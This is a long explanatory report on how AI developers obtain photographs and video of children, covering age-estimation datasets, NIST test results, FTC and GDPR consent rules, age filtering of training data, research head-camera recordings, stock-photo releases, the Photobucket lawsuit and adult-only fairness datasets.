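Brazil and Australia now require many online services to find out which of their users are children. According to Keller and Heckman's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Policy Statement Promoting Age-Verification Technology*, several US states have also passed laws requiring age checks for some apps and services. The simplest check is to ask users for their date of birth, which Brazil's regulator found inadequate in the TikTok case. Identity documents are more reliable, but many 14-year-olds have none, and many adults do not want to upload one to a website.

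Age estimation software needs only a selfie from the user, but training it to recognise 15-year-olds requires pictures of 15-year-olds. Laws meant to protect children therefore create a demand for photographs of children labelled with their ages.

### How an estimator learns

A developer starts with face photographs of people whose ages are known. The software estimates an age for each photograph, and the developer's program adjusts the software's internal numbers based on the difference in years between the estimate and the true age. After many rounds, the developer tests the software on people who were not in the training data.

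Age estimation software is usually scored by its mean absolute error, the average size of its mistakes regardless of direction. If the software estimates a 12-year-old as 14, a 15-year-old as 14 and a 17-year-old as 18, the errors are two years, one year and one year, for a mean of 1.3 years. The score does not show whether the software tends to make people too old or too young, which matters when the purpose is to keep children out.

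The training pictures have to include plenty of people on both sides of each legal age limit. *Facial Age Estimation* (Guest, Lievens and colleagues, 2025) points out that these limits are mostly at young ages, such as 13, 16 and 18, and that access to large collections of faces near those ages is highly restricted. The age labels also need to be precise. A label that gives only the year of birth can be wrong by almost a year, which is a large error for software that must separate 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds.

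### The public datasets

*Applying Artificial Intelligence for Age Estimation in Digital Forensic Investigations* (Grübl and Lallie, 2022) compares 16 face datasets because police need to estimate the ages of victims in pictures of child sexual abuse. Its table lists each dataset's size, age range and availability, but not whether anyone consented.

FG-NET, published in 2004, contains only 1,002 pictures of 82 people, but about 61% of the pictures show someone under 16, an unusually high share. The pictures came largely from personal photo collections, and some people appear at ages as much as 45 years apart. Adults who give researchers their own childhood pictures can consent for themselves, so researchers don't need to ask a parent. But old prints differ from phone selfies, and Grübl and Lallie criticise the dataset's lack of racial diversity.

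IMDB-WIKI is about 500 times larger. Its builders collected 524,230 pictures of celebrities from the film site IMDb and from Wikipedia, without asking the people in them. Public dates of birth let them calculate ages automatically. Few celebrities are young children, so software trained on the dataset is unreliable for that age group. Grübl and Lallie tested such software on 327 pictures of people aged 20 or under and found average errors as low as 1.79 years for adolescents, but less accurate results for children under 10.

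Other datasets filled the gap with ordinary people's pictures from the web. Adience contains 26,580 pictures of 2,284 people aged up to 60, taken from Flickr albums. UTKFace, released in 2017, has more than 20,000 faces from infancy to old age. Its builders did not know most of the ages, so they estimated them with software trained on IMDB-WIKI and had a person check the results. The newer FairFace takes most of its pictures from YFCC100M, the Flickr collection that also supplied MegaFace, and paid workers sorted the faces into age bands. In all three, the labels for children are partly or wholly estimates, and no parent gave permission for this use.

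One team asked parents for permission and collected 1,655 pictures of 287 people aged up to 25, 40% of them 16 or under, for a dataset called ageCFBP. Grübl and Lallie note that this method does not scale, and the dataset has remained private. Other researchers can therefore download the scraped pictures but not the ones that parents agreed to. This is probably unavoidable, since a parent who lets one team use a picture has not agreed to its publication.

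### How Yoti gets labelled faces

Yoti, a British company that sells age checks, has a source of labelled faces that academic researchers lack. People who set up its identity app take a selfie and scan an identity document, which gives the company a face with a confirmed date of birth. Yoti says it trains on pictures of app users aged 13 and over, who can opt out, and that it collected pictures of younger children separately, with their parents' consent.

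The division at 13 matches the age at which a child in Britain can consent to an online service. But failing to opt out is not consent, so Yoti presumably relies on legitimate interests for the teenagers' pictures.

In the regulatory sandbox of the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, Yoti worked on extending its software to children aged 6 to 12. Companies in the sandbox get the regulator's advice while they develop a product, but this does not mean the regulator approves the finished product. The regulator thinks that estimating age from a face does not involve the specially protected kind of biometric data, as long as nobody uses the picture to identify the person.

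Guest and colleagues reach the same conclusion about Article 9 of the GDPR. They also cite Sas and Mühlberg, who argue that face pictures deserve stronger protection anyway because they can reveal ethnicity or a health condition. Illinois courts are less predictable, so a provider collecting children's faces there would be wise to get a parent's signed release.

### What the US government test found

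The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the main independent test of age estimation software. Developers submit programs, and the agency runs them on photographs the developers never see. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) covered 33 programs by its August 2025 update.

According to NIST, the test uses about 11.5 million photographs from four US government collections:

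- 6.2 million visa photographs taken at consular offices in Mexico, of people of all ages;
- 1.5 million police photographs taken after arrests, of people aged 17 and over;
- 1.1 million photographs from immigration offices, of people aged 14 and over who were born in more than 100 countries;
- 2.7 million webcam pictures from border crossings, of people aged 14 and over.

Only the Mexican visa collection includes children under 14, so the results for younger children come from applicants in a single country. The collection contains about 1.7 million pictures of people under 18, far more than any of the public datasets described above. Families supplied these pictures to apply for visas, not to test software.

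The table shows the mean absolute error, in years, of four programs on the visa photographs. Regula and Incode are identity-checking companies, and the fourth program comes from Brno University of Technology in the Czech Republic.

| True age | Regula | Yoti | Incode | Brno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 1.56 | 1.10 | 1.55 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 1.14 | 1.36 | 1.41 |
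| 9 | 1.00 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 2.68 |
| 12 | 1.46 | 1.78 | 2.03 | 6.83 |
| 15 | 2.13 | 1.85 | 2.71 | 11.34 |
| 17 | 2.20 | 2.23 | 2.69 | 11.74 |

The Brno program is very accurate on babies but too inaccurate to be useful on teenagers, so a single average score for all children can be misleading. The commercial programs also get worse in the teens, where most legal age limits fall. With an average error of almost two years at age 15, no program in the table can reliably determine whether someone is at least 16, Australia's minimum age for social media.

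Yoti claims that the version of its program tested in 2024 had the lowest average error for ages 6 to 17 on the visa photographs, at 2.0 years. Hanaoka and colleagues' figures for that version give the same average. Yoti was also the most accurate for ages 13 to 16 in July 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*. Regula's program, added a month later, has a lower average error for ages 6 to 17, about 1.5 years against 1.7 for Yoti's newer version.

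Because the estimates are uncertain, shops and websites usually set the cut-off well above the legal limit. Where the age limit is 18, a "Challenge 25" policy lets through anyone who appears to be 25 or over, and everyone else has to prove their age another way. On the immigration office photographs, the share of 17-year-olds estimated to be 25 or over ranged from 1.9% for the best program to 52% for the worst. In the May 2026 update, the lowest rate was 1.7%, for a program from the German company Dermalog, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. That figure is probably also for 17-year-olds, in which case the best rate has barely changed since the previous August.

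Error rates also vary by sex and region of birth. Regula's program estimated that about 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa were 25 or older, but it made this mistake with none of the 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. Hanaoka and colleagues found that most programs made this mistake more often with girls. Training on more pictures of girls from the regions with high error rates might narrow the difference, but the developer would have to collect those pictures from children there.

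### The US exception for age checks

In 2025 the FTC refused to exempt age-estimation photographs from the American children's privacy rule, so a service could need a parent's permission before checking whether a visitor was young enough for the rule to apply. On 25 February 2026 the FTC issued a policy statement that did not amend the rule but promised not to enforce it against some services that collect children's information without verifiable parental consent "for the sole purpose of determining a user's age".

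The promise covers services for a general audience and those with a mixed audience of children and older people. It does not cover a service aimed mainly at children, such as the sticker app in the earlier section. As the FTC describes the conditions, an operator must:

- use and disclose the information only to determine age;
- delete it promptly once the check is done;
- share it only with companies that it has taken reasonable steps to confirm can protect it;
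- tell parents and children clearly what it collects;
- keep it secure;
- take reasonable steps to establish that the method is likely to be reasonably accurate.

Suppose a general video site asks visitors for a selfie and sends it to an age-checking company. The promise covers sending a ten-year-old's selfie to the company, which estimates the child's age and returns the answer. If either company keeps the picture to train a better estimator, the promise no longer applies, because the picture is being used for something other than determining that child's age. The site would need a parent's verifiable consent for the training, as it would have before the statement.

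The restriction also applies to outside companies hired to do the age check. They must use the information only for that check and delete it promptly, according to PPC Land's *FTC gives age verification tech a COPPA enforcement shield* and Mondaq's *FTC signals relaxed COPPA enforcement for age verification technologies*. IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices* reports that the FTC may still act against companies that use the information for other purposes.

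The rule protects only children under 13, but a site does not know who is under 13 until it has checked, and the deletion condition covers all the information collected for the check, including pictures of teenagers. If a company kept the pictures of everyone who appeared to be 13 or over, it would also keep those of many 12-year-olds, because age estimates at that age are off by about a year and a half on average.

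Most of these selfies would make poor training data anyway, because the company has only its software's estimate of the person's age, and training on those estimates would reinforce the software's mistakes. The useful pictures are of people who fail the check and then show an identity document, because each pairs a face near the age limit with a confirmed date of birth. The deletion condition stops companies from building a collection of them.

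Under the statement, operators should therefore use accurate software but cannot use children's selfies to improve it. That seems a sensible trade-off for the children, who would otherwise have to let their faces be used as training data to enter a website. But it favours companies such as Yoti that already have labelled pictures from elsewhere over newcomers, which would have to recruit families.

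The protection for operators is also fairly weak. The FTC's statement lasts only until the agency withdraws it or amends the rule, and it does not bind state attorneys general. Brazil's Digital Statute protects children more firmly, because its ban on reusing age-check data is part of the law.

### Keeping children out of a dataset

Dataset builders can also use the same software to remove children from training data. They run it on every face and delete each picture in which someone appears to be below a cut-off age. How well this works depends on the cut-off, the software and the picture quality.

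Suppose a dataset has 10 million pictures of minors, spread evenly from birth to age 17, and 90 million of adults, spread evenly from 18 to 71, with one person in each picture. It then has about 556,000 pictures for each year of childhood and 1.67 million for each year of adulthood.

Suppose a filter removes pictures of people who appear to be under 18, and its age estimates are wrong by 2.2 years on average. Regula's program had that average error both for 17-year-olds in the visa photographs and for adults aged 18 to 24 in the immigration office photographs. If overestimates are as large as underestimates, the overestimates average 1.1 years across everyone. The filter would then miss the equivalent of 1.1 year groups of children, or about 611,000 pictures, and wrongly remove 1.1 year groups of adults, or 1.8 million pictures. It would probably miss more children than that, because Regula's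 program overestimated ages in the visa photographs by 1.2 years on average.

Hanaoka and colleagues measured the error rates for a cut-off at 25 directly. The table uses their rates for ages 14 to 17 and for adults, and is based on the assumption that no child under 14 appears to be 25. AIlu, a Chinese company, had the highest rate of missed minors in the test.

| Software and cut-off | Minors left in | Adults removed |
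|---|---|---|
| Regula, 18 | 611,000 | 1.8 million |
| Regula, 25 | 23,000 | 11.3 million |
| Yoti, 25 | 74,000 | 8.3 million |
| AIlu, 25 | 860,000 | 4.3 million |

Raising the cut-off from 18 to 25 with Regula's program reduces the number of missed minors by about 96%, but excludes six times as many adults. Most of the excluded adults are under 25, so the remaining training data would include far fewer students and young parents. The choice of software matters as much as the cut-off, since AIlu's program misses more minors with a cut-off of 25 than Regula's does with a cut-off of 18.

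These rates come from posed photographs taken in an office. On the border webcam pictures, Regula's program let through three to four times as many teenagers, which would raise the 23,000 to roughly 80,000. Web photographs are probably harder still because of their odd angles, hats and bad light.

The face detector may miss more pictures of minors than the age estimator does. The software can estimate ages only for faces that a detector has found, and the detector used for CommonPool found no face in roughly 5% of the pictures that contained one. At that rate, about 500,000 pictures of minors in the example would never reach the age estimator. A builder who wants to leave children out would gain more from a better face detector than from a better age estimator, and could also delete pictures in which a second program detects a person but the face detector finds no face.

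An age filter may also miss the same minors each time. Hanaoka and colleagues tested 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, taken between the ages of 20 and 43. All six programs in the first edition overestimated his age throughout that period, generally by about five years. If the same happens with teenagers, a filter will let through the same mature-looking 16-year-olds in every dataset it cleans, and running it again will not catch them.

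Builders should therefore treat an age filter as a way to reduce the number of children in a dataset, not as proof that none remain. Under the GDPR, age filtering and face blurring are both safeguards, but each is itself a use of personal data.

The filter also needs pictures of children, because software trained only on adults has no examples of what it should remove. Yoti says it gets parental consent for the youngest children and offers teenagers an opt-out, which at least gives a regulator a legal basis to examine. A builder who downloads a free estimator trained on UTKFace would be keeping some children out of a dataset by using scraped pictures of others.

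Using another company's model could also cause legal trouble for the builder of an age filter. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said it expects companies that deploy someone else's model to check appropriately that the developer did not train it on unlawfully processed data. The builder would therefore need to ask the supplier where the children's faces came from and what their parents agreed to.

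## Donated, recorded and licensed photographs of children

A supplier can tell a developer what parents agreed to only if someone asked the parents. Most of the datasets described so far started with pictures already on the web, but a few projects asked people first. Australian researchers invite adults to donate photographs of their own childhoods, and developmental psychologists ask parents to put small cameras on their babies' heads. Stock photo agencies, which sell pictures to advertisers and publishers, require a parent's signature for any recognisable child in a picture sold for commercial use. These agencies now use their catalogues for AI.

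### Adults who donate their own childhood pictures

My Pictures Matter is a campaign by AiLECS, a laboratory that Monash University in Melbourne runs with the Australian Federal Police (AFP). AiLECS wants to build software that sorts the files on a seized computer, so officers do not have to look through tens of thousands of pictures to find the ones that show child abuse. The AFP says it will use the software only on devices and websites it already suspects.

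The researchers do not train on abuse material because the victims never agreed to such a use, Australian police may not share the material with outsiders, and seized collections cover some ages and ethnic groups poorly (Rolan and Lewis, 2024, *The perpetual twilight of records*). The laboratory plans to teach software to recognise sexual content and children separately, and to flag files that contain both. The software can learn from adult pornography made with consent and from ordinary pictures of children. Police will probably still need real abuse material to test the finished tool.

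Other universities have used ordinary pictures of children, which are easy to find. Rolan and Lewis list large collections from León in Spain and from Dublin whose builders gathered the pictures from the web without anyone's consent. The University of Adelaide used Australian passport photographs. The parents had consented, but only because they could not apply for a child's passport without accepting further uses of the picture.

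My Pictures Matter accepts photographs only from people aged 18 or over, and only of themselves as children, so no parent has to decide for a child. But a donated photograph of a three-year-old is at least fifteen years old, so the clothes, rooms and image quality will differ from those in the files that police seize today.

Contributors use a web app that explains the project, takes their consent, and lets them upload pictures and note the age, place and decade. Their consent covers only research on software to counter child abuse material and excludes face recognition. The only contact detail the laboratory collects is an email address, which it stores separately from the pictures, according to The New Daily's *Childhood photos sought to help end abuse* (2022). Monash owns the collection. An AFP employee who works in the laboratory may use the pictures for its research but not in police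 operations.

Consent is weakest for the other people in a picture. An adult who donated a photograph of her childhood birthday party would have to declare that the other children in it had agreed, and the laboratory would have to take her word for it. Checking would mean collecting their names, which the researchers decided was worse than not checking. One contributor later realised that a person in a picture had not agreed. The laboratory deleted that picture and kept the contributor's other pictures.

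Monash University's *Crowdsourcing to combat child abuse* promises that contributors can change their permissions or withdraw pictures at any time. This works well for the collection itself, because the system tracks consent for each picture. Withdrawal is harder to handle in the fixed versions that the laboratory plans to prepare for researchers, because removing a picture means nobody can repeat an earlier experiment exactly. Rolan and Lewis admit that balancing withdrawal against repeatability is complex. The laboratory also knows contributors only by email address, so it cannot reach people whose address lapses, and they may struggle to show which pictures are theirs.

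The campaign opened in June 2022 and aimed to collect at least 100,000 pictures by the end of that year. By September 2023 the laboratory had fewer than 1,000, a rate at which reaching the target would take more than a century. The first phase alone needed 10,000, and because of the shortfall the AFP made its first nationwide appeal that month for help against online child abuse.

Rolan and Lewis give two convincing reasons for the shortfall. Many people distrust a face collection linked to the police, and the consent process asks contributors to read and think, whereas online campaigns spread when people share them without doing either. News reports sometimes misdescribed the project, so the laboratory added more explanation to a website that was already hard to read.

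### Home video from head cameras

Psychologists who study how babies learn record what babies see with cameras the babies wear. The best-known collection, SAYCam, covers three children, known as S, A and Y, from about 6 to 32 months old. Each wore a camera for about two hours a week, mostly at home. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) gives a total of 472 hours, including 194 from S. Other researchers report up to about 500 hours, mainly because they count more for S.

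A newer collection, BabyView, uses a camera with better sound and a taller field of view. Its first 2025 release had more than 800 hours of video from 31 children, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026).

A university researcher in the United States normally needs approval for such a study from an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that protects people who take part in research. The procedure at Indiana University, set out in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), shows what this involves:

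1. The researchers contacted parents from a list of families who had signed up to hear about studies.
2. They explained the study and left the parents alone to decide.
3. Parents who agreed learned to fit the camera and took it home.
4. At the end, a researcher visited, went through the video with the parent, and deleted whatever the parent wanted removed.

The parents could see what they were agreeing to share, which parents of children in web datasets cannot do. But a head camera points away from the child wearing it and mostly records hands, toys and other people, including siblings and visitors who signed no consent form. The Indiana researchers decided to mask the faces in their video before depositing it, and to share unmasked video only where it contains no identifiable face. Masking faces does not remove voices, and anyone who knows the family might still recognise their kitchen.

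Researchers get SAYCam through Databrary, an online library of video for behavioural research. They must apply with the approval of their own institution's ethics board, as *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) explains. According to *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), all nonprofit institutions can get access.

Restricting access to recordings made with consent can leave researchers relying on those with the weakest permission. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026) tests how well AI systems understand young children's gestures and glances, using YouTube videos, recordings from a research archive that requires registration, and sessions from a programme that coaches parents. Caregivers in the coaching programme had consented to research, and the researchers kept its videos out of the public release, along with the questions and notes based on them. The YouTube videos were covered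 only by the terms of the dataset that had collected them.

Access rules protect the SAYCam videos better than they protect models trained on them, because anyone can download a published model without applying to Databrary. The risk to the families is probably small, but nobody has to assess it before each release. Because the videos come from only three homes, the same rooms and faces appear many thousands of times in the training data, and that kind of repetition made pictures easier to extract from Stable Diffusion.

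### What models have learned from the babies' video

In the 2020 study, researchers trained a model on unlabeled SAYCam video. They then tested it on about 58,000 frames from S's recordings, sorted into 26 categories of everyday things. The model had learned features that let it tell many of the categories apart.

In 2024 Vong and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had trained a model on 61 hours of S's video and transcripts of the speech in it. Given a word and four pictures, the model chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Only S had enough transcribed speech for this, so the result might have been particular to S. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used software to transcribe the recordings of all three children, which gave seven times as much data, and found that models could learn words from each child's experience.

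Researchers had less success with physics. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* tested a model with a method psychologists use on babies who cannot yet talk. The researchers showed the model two similar scenes, one containing something impossible, and measured how far each departed from what the model predicted. Training on SAYCam did not significantly improve the model's ability to tell possible scenes from impossible ones. The footage amounts to about 0.01% of what the leading video models train on, so the result does not show that a larger collection of the same kind would fail.

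The babies' video is also poorly suited to software that learns from images paired with words. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) used BabyView recordings with 325 hours of speech from the families of 19 children, and found that parents seldom name a thing while the child is looking at it. Web captions describe their pictures far more often than parents' speech describes what the child sees.

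This work helps scientists understand how children learn, but it does not meet the industry's needs. Hundreds of hours of video from three children yield a huge number of frames showing very few different children. A carmaker needs images of thousands of different children seen from the road, and an age-checking company needs thousands of faces.

### Guardian releases and AI training

Stock agencies have photographs of many different children. A photographer who sells a picture of a recognisable person for advertising needs a model release, a signed form in which the person permits commercial use. If the person is a minor, usually under 18, a parent or guardian signs.

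Under the standard forms, the guardian lets the photographer, and anyone the photographer sells to, use the picture in any medium for almost any purpose except pornography or defamation. Buyers may crop it, alter it and combine it with other material. The permission is worldwide and permanent, and the guardian cannot withdraw it or claim further payment.

Organisations outside the industry use similar wording. The Museum of the Home in London has a *Photo and audio consent form for parents or guardians of under 18s* that lets it keep a child's photographs and voice recordings permanently. They are mainly for a digital visitor guide, but other uses "may include – but are not limited to" the museum's website, posters and funding applications. Parents who sign cannot tell whether those other uses include AI training.

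An older release that allows use for any purpose probably covers training under contract law, because the usual exceptions do not mention it. The same release almost certainly fails as consent under the GDPR, because a parent who signed in 2012 did not have image generators in mind and the form does not let them withdraw consent. An agency in Europe would do better to rely on legitimate interests. It would have a stronger case than a scraper, because a family that posed for a commercial photographer expected strangers to use the picture.

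Older stock releases also lack the written notice that the Illinois biometric law requires before a company measures a face. In 2022 Getty Images introduced a new release form with wording on biometric data and machine learning, which suggests its lawyers did not think the old wording was enough.

The large agencies describe their image generators as safe because they own or license the pictures used to train them. Adobe says it trained its Firefly models on Adobe Stock, openly licensed pictures and works whose copyright has expired. Getty Images and the chipmaker Nvidia trained a generator on Getty's commercial pictures, leaving out news photographs. Shutterstock has licensed pictures to OpenAI and other developers, and lets photographers keep their work out of future deals.

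All three require a guardian's signature for pictures of minors and prohibit sexual content involving children. None of them appears to have stated whether its training data includes pictures of minors, or to have gone back to guardians who signed older forms. Their assurances mostly concern copyright and are meant for customers who fear a lawsuit. Shutterstock offers its opt-out to the photographer, so a mother whose daughter modelled for a toy advertisement cannot use it.

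### Photobucket's old albums

Photobucket, a photo hosting site, tried to obtain permission for its archive retroactively. At its peak it had more than 100 million registered users and 13 billion images. Most users left after it raised its hosting fees in 2017, but their pictures stayed on the site. In April 2024 it was negotiating with AI companies to license the archive, according to PetaPixel's *Photobucket Sued for Licensing Billions of Users’ Images to Train AI* (2024).

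In 2024 Photobucket emailed its former users, asking whether they wanted to keep or delete their accounts. According to *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, anyone who clicked a link in the email, even to delete an account, was shown new terms that let the company derive biometric information from the pictures for AI. Users who did not opt out within 45 days of 22 July 2024 would count as having agreed. According to the complaint, as summarised in Olshan's *Colorado Federal Court Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed*, users could not keep their pictures on the site and refuse the AI use.

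Four people sued Photobucket in Colorado in December 2024. The company replied that it had never shared any photographs for AI and that negotiations alone had injured nobody, according to Mealey's *Image Hosting Service* (2026). On 10 March 2026 Judge Philip Brimmer accepted part of this argument. The plaintiffs may ask the court to stop the plan but may not claim damages, so they cannot recover the fixed sums in the Illinois law in this suit.

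The judge then considered who had accepted the new terms, which required private arbitration instead of a lawsuit:

- Mac Pierce last logged in in 2014. Under the terms Pierce had accepted, continued use of the site meant agreeing to changes, and the judge held that leaving old pictures on a site is not using it.
- Valerie Cumming had stopped using the site by 2013 and was not bound either, for much the same reason.
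- Niki Hughes had last logged in by 2011 but was bound, because the 2006 terms advised users to check the site for changes.
- Sean Hughes never had an account. Niki Hughes had uploaded pictures of him, and the judge held that the terms did not bind him.

Eric Goldman's blog calls the ruling on Niki Hughes "wild" because it requires a user to keep checking a site 13 years after leaving it. The criticism is fair, especially because Pierce's terms contained a similar reminder.

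The ruling on Sean Hughes is the most important one for children. Like him, a child in a parent's album was photographed by someone else and is not party to any agreement. If other courts follow the ruling, a hosting company cannot use its terms of service to bind the children in its users' albums, even when those terms bind the users. The company would then lack the children's permission, but the children would still need a law that requires that permission.

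News reports disagreed about who had won. Law360 wrote that the suit could largely go ahead, while Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2026) stressed that the judge had paused the other plaintiffs' claims until Niki Hughes's arbitration ends. The judge also closed the case administratively, which takes it off the active list without deciding it. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In complex decision, Judge Brimmer administratively closes lawsuit v. Photobucket* (2026), any party can have it reopened by showing good cause. The case does not appear to have been reopened, and no court has decided whether the plan was lawful.

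### The child's own agreement

Privacy laws mostly govern who may consent on a child's behalf. Research ethics also requires assent, the child's own agreement after an explanation the child can follow. In *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) recommend getting both the guardian's consent and the child's assent for pictures used to test computer vision systems. They say researchers should not collect the data if the child is unwilling, even if the guardian consents.

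A photographer could easily ask a six-year-old for her assent by saying, "We would like to show your picture to a computer so that it learns what children look like." She could understand that and say no, but the standard stock release has no place for her answer. Assent does not help with a baby wearing a head camera, who can pull the camera off but cannot object to the recordings being used in a dataset. Even a young child's assent does not settle much, since a girl who agrees at six may mind very much at fourteen.

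In American law, a parent's consent can bind a child who later objects to the use of her photographs. In *Shields v. Gross* (1983), the actor Brooke Shields tried to stop a photographer from using pictures she had posed for at age ten. Her mother had signed unrestricted releases. New York's highest court held that Shields could not cancel them, because state law let a parent consent on a child's behalf. An older minor can usually cancel a contract she signed herself, so Shields would have been in a stronger position if she had signed the releases instead of her mother.

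European law is more protective. Under Recital 65 of the GDPR, the right to erasure is particularly relevant when people consented as children without fully understanding the risks, and they keep the right as adults. There is an exception for scientific research that erasure would seriously harm, and a laboratory with only three children in its dataset could argue that deleting one child's photographs would do so.

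Studies that plan for withdrawal of consent usually plan for withdrawal by the parent. The *Services Australia Parent/Guardian Withdrawal of Consent Form* from The MadeHER Project, an Australian health study, lets a parent choose whether the researchers destroy the child's information or keep what they have. A separate clause covers information they have already analysed or published. Image datasets would need a similar clause for trained models.

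Andrews and colleagues suggest dynamic consent, in which people use an online service to review and change their permission over the years. For large datasets, they also suggest a board of participants that decides on new uses. Neither idea is expensive for a small collection. The three SAYCam children must all be at least eight by now, which is old enough to watch some of the footage and give an opinion. Databrary requires applicants to get approval from an ethics board, but not from the children.

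### What each kind of permission costs

Prices for licensed pictures are low. Reuters reported in April 2024 that the picture agency Freepik had licensed most of its archive of 200 million images at two to four cents each, and that Photobucket had discussed rates from five cents to a dollar per photograph. Even at five cents each, licensing all 13 billion of Photobucket's images would have brought in $650 million.

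| | My Pictures Matter | SAYCam and BabyView | Stock agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees | The person pictured, as an adult | Parents; bystanders usually do not | A parent or guardian |
| Scale | Fewer than 1,000 pictures by September 2023 | 34 children, about 1,300 hours | Millions of pictures |
| Main cost | Recruiting, explaining and checking | Equipment, home visits, years of recording | A few cents a picture in bulk |
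| Withdrawal | One picture at a time, at any point | Parents can have video deleted before researchers share it, as at Indiana | The standard form rules it out |
| Does the permission cover training? | Yes, for one stated purpose | For research; AI training is a later and less obvious use | As a contract, probably; as specific consent, no |

At Freepik's prices, the 100,000 pictures that the Australian laboratory wanted would cost at most $4,000. The price is so low because nobody asks the families for consent again. If an agency did ask, and each family took fifteen minutes of a clerk's time at $20 an hour, asking would cost $5 a picture, at least 125 times the price of the picture. A developer who needs one picture each of 10,000 children would pay $50,000 for this, which is small beside the cost of training a large model. For a collection with a hundred million pictures of children, the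 cost would be $500 million, assuming the agency could still find the families.

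## Datasets that leave children out, and synthetic replacements

Companies that pay people for pictures of themselves can avoid the question of guardians' consent by recruiting only adults. Sony and Meta have published the best-documented datasets of this kind. Both companies built them mainly to let developers test whether computer vision systems work equally well for different groups of people. Because nobody under 18 took part, the tests don't measure how well the systems work for children.

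### Consent from adults only

Sony's research arm, Sony AI, released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in November 2025. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews et al., 2025) describes how outside companies recruited contributors online. These people sent in photographs of themselves, some taken years earlier, and reported their own age, ancestry and other details. Developers can run an existing system on the pictures to see which groups it fails on.

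Everyone pictured signed a consent form that Sony wrote to meet the GDPR. The recruiting companies had to pay contributors at least the local minimum wage for their time, and the median contributor received twelve times that. Sony used an image generator to paint over bystanders who had not consented, and staff then checked every picture by hand.

Contributors can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), Sony allows itself 30 days to handle a request. It then releases a new version without the person's pictures and emails every registered user, telling them to delete the old one. Sony knows who has downloaded FHIBE, whereas LAION could only appeal publicly to whoever held its old dataset. Withdrawal does not affect technology that others have already derived from the pictures, but the licence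 limits this problem by prohibiting training, except of tools that detect or reduce bias.

Meta's Casual Conversations datasets consist of short videos of paid participants talking. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) describes the first, which Meta recorded in five American cities. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, with participants from seven countries who may withdraw at any time. Meta's *Casual Conversations v2 dataset* page gives an email address for removal requests. Meta does not appear to have published how much it paid participants.

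| Dataset | People | Material | Ages | Training allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | 1,981 | 10,318 photographs | 18 to 75 | Only for tools against bias |
| Casual Conversations | 3,011 | 45,186 videos | 18 and over | No |
| Casual Conversations v2 | 5,567 | 26,467 videos | Adults | Yes, but not on labels such as age, gender and disability |

The age limit can mislead developers. Xiang and colleagues found that people aged 18 to 29 were often among the groups on which systems worked best. A developer might conclude that systems work better on younger people, but for face recognition the trend reverses below 18.

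### What the law forbids and what it makes costly

Sony required contributors to be above the age of majority where they lived and able to enter into contracts, and Meta describes its participants as adults. Neither company appears to have explained why it excluded minors.

None of the seven laws compared in the first section forbids a company from paying for a child's photograph with a parent's permission. Two years earlier, Andrews and colleagues, a group of Sony researchers that included Xiang, had recommended getting both a guardian's consent and the child's assent for photographs of children. FHIBE also has no childhood photographs of adults, although these don't need a guardian's consent. Sony accepted photographs taken with devices released since 2011, when a contributor who was 18 in 2023 would have been about six.

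Sony also excluded some adults, including residents of Illinois, Texas, California, Washington and mainland China. Illinois law allows such a project if participants sign a release. Hutiri and Hoag do not explain the exclusion, but Andrews and colleagues had advised against using software that requires biometric identifiers to find the faces or bodies of people from those four states who have not consented. Sony probably wanted to avoid lawsuits, and it may have set the age limit for a similar reason.

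Collecting children's pictures would still have been harder. Sony removed 3,848 images because it suspected that the contributor was not the person pictured. A child's picture would normally come from someone else, so Sony would have had to check that the contributor was the child's parent. It also discarded 5,855 of the 28,703 images it collected, about a fifth, because of problems with consent or copyright forms, and requiring a second signature would lead to more errors. Generous pay could also mean that a parent's consent was not freely given, as the Danish regulator found with influencers.

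Sony published its costs, which few dataset builders do. It paid about $308,500 for the 28,703 images, or $10.75 each. The final dataset included 10,318 of them, so each published image cost about $29.90. Quality checks, legal services and the website added about $450,000, which raises the cost per published image to $73.51. These figures exclude the salaries of 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project, at least part-time, over two to three years.

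Asking guardians would cost little by comparison. At the earlier estimate of $5 of a clerk's time per family, asking the guardians of 2,000 children would cost $10,000, so price does not explain why a test set of this size has no children. At $29.90 an image, the 4.75 million faces in MegaFace's training release would have cost $142 million, which does explain why developers scrape their training data. Andrews and colleagues concede that their recommendations may not scale to datasets of billions of images, and suggest that smaller organisations pool their resources.

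### Children in the street

The problem extends beyond face datasets, since a car has to detect a child's whole body. In 2023 Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on street photographs with about 20,000 age labels. The detectors' miss rate was roughly 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults.

Missing training data is one possible cause of the gap between how well detectors find children and adults, and size is another. A six-year-old is about 1.15 metres tall and an adult about 1.7 metres, so a child 20 metres from the camera takes up about as many pixels in height as an adult 30 metres away. A detector that often misses adults at 30 metres would probably miss children at 20 metres even if its training data had included as many children as adults. Collecting more pictures of children would not remove this part of the gap, though a sharper camera might.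 Parked cars also hide children from the camera more easily than adults.

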